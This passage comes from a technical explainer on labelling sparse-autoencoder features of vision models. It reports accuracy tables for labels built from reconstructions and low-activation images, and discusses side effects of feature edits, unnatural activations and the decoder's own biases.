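| The same, with reconstructions | 64–68% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| The same, with low-activation images | 68–73% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| The same, with both | 69–75% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

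The first row is the most direct test of labels. A label written from the most strongly activating images was only 9 to 13 points better than guessing on birds and cars. The task is deliberately hard because the label has to separate two similar photographs, but users need labels that can do this to understand why a classifier chose one species over a similar one.

Adding low-activation images to the strongly activating ones raised accuracy on birds and cars by 4 to 7 points. Then adding reconstructions raised it by another 1 to 2 points. Each figure has a chance variation of at least 0.6 points, so a single gain of 1 to 2 points would not be convincing, but reconstructions raised accuracy in all six combinations for birds and cars.

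On ImageNet the results are mixed. With DINOv3, reconstructions lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%, or from 76.9% to 76.2% when the evaluator also had low-activation images. Gu and colleagues say the photographs in ImageNet pairs are easier to tell apart because the classes are broader. That would explain a small benefit, but not a loss. The SAE for ImageNet also reconstructed DINOv3's activations less accurately than the other three SAEs did, so its features may be less clean.

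#### Whether the pictures improve the label

In most of these conditions the evaluator compared images with images and never used a label. It could succeed by noticing a resemblance that it couldn't name. Gu and colleagues therefore had the model write a sentence from each kind of evidence, for 200 bird features, and repeated the test with only the sentence:

| Evidence used | Sentence | Images themselves |
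|---|---|---|
| Most strongly activating images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| With reconstructions | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| With low-activation images | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| With both | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Low-activation images, included for contrast, improved the written labels by more than 4 points, and adding reconstructions gave no further improvement. Anything the evaluator learned from the reconstructions was lost when it was condensed into one sentence. Low-activation images are therefore more useful than reconstructions for improving labels, and they require fewer resources.

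The differences between rows are more reliable than the exact scores, because every row uses the same features. Another sample of 200 features from the same dataset and backbone scored 70.6% in what seems to be the same condition as the 63.4% here.

Gu and colleagues' test would have excluded the water feature, because they dropped features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. They located the background using boxes around the birds, cars and other objects. This made the test cleaner, but it removed the features most likely to get a misleading label such as "duck".

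### Side effects and unnatural activations

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* that an explanation of a vision model should be understandable, testable by controlled experiments and precise enough to allow intervention. By this standard, an SAE feature is a hypothesis to test. Precision is the hardest requirement to meet because changing one feature can change others.

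Gu and colleagues checked this by running each decoded picture through the backbone and the SAE again. For features of single patches, the activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, compared with about half for random changes. In the rest, the picture was meant to show more of a feature, but the feature's activation stayed the same or fell. A viewer can't see this in the picture and could easily name the wrong property.

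The results were better for features of the whole image. The decoder accepts only patch vectors, so Gu and colleagues changed a whole-image feature indirectly. They found the patch features that most influence it and moved the patch vectors along a combination of those features' dictionary vectors. The whole-image feature then changed in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. Combining more than 32 patch features also made the change more specific to that feature than following the raw gradient, which is the direction that raises the feature fastest.

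The raw gradient produced an unnatural activation. At one strength, it raised the target feature inside the network by 342.5, but after the picture was decoded and encoded again, the feature was 18.5 lower than before. The large internal change didn't correspond to anything the decoder could show. An edit of the same size using 256 patch features raised the target feature by only 99.8 inside the network, but the feature was still 33.9 higher after decoding and re-encoding.

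Strong edits of any kind can have this problem. Multiplying an activation by four may take it outside the range found in real photographs. A negative $\gamma$ makes the feature's activation negative, which never happens when the SAE uses a ReLU. Kulkarni and colleagues went further by activating one feature everywhere in a blank image and, in one version, setting all others to zero. The result shows how a model responds to an input it would never normally receive, and the feature may have a different effect at moderate strength in a photograph of a pond.

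Changing a feature can also have side effects because of what it represents. For the three whole-image bird features that Gu and colleagues examined most closely, the most influential patch feature was active mainly away from the object. Changing only that feature altered almost the entire picture.

### The decoder's own habits

Like a text-to-image model, the decoder may draw things together because they usually appear together. If a small increase in the water feature makes a scene more like a pond, the decoder may add reeds or a duck. Gu and colleagues compare each edited picture with one decoded from the unedited activations instead of with the original photograph. This controls for faults that the decoder makes in both pictures, but not for details it adds in response to the edit.

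One could test for such habits by giving the evaluator reconstructions made with an unrelated feature. If these helped as much as reconstructions made with the right feature, the gain would come from having more pictures of birds. The paired test doesn't include this control. The losses on ImageNet suggest that the reconstructions affect the evaluator's choices, but don't show that it learns the right property from them.

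Even a perfect decoder would show only the feature's dictionary vector, not which images activate the feature. If the water feature's dictionary vector has absorbed part of the direction for "duck", the nearest word might be "duck", LLaVA might output "duck" when the feature is activated, and the decoded picture might show a duck. The feature would still be active on every image of a lake without ducks. All three results would come from the same vector, so their agreement would not confirm the label.
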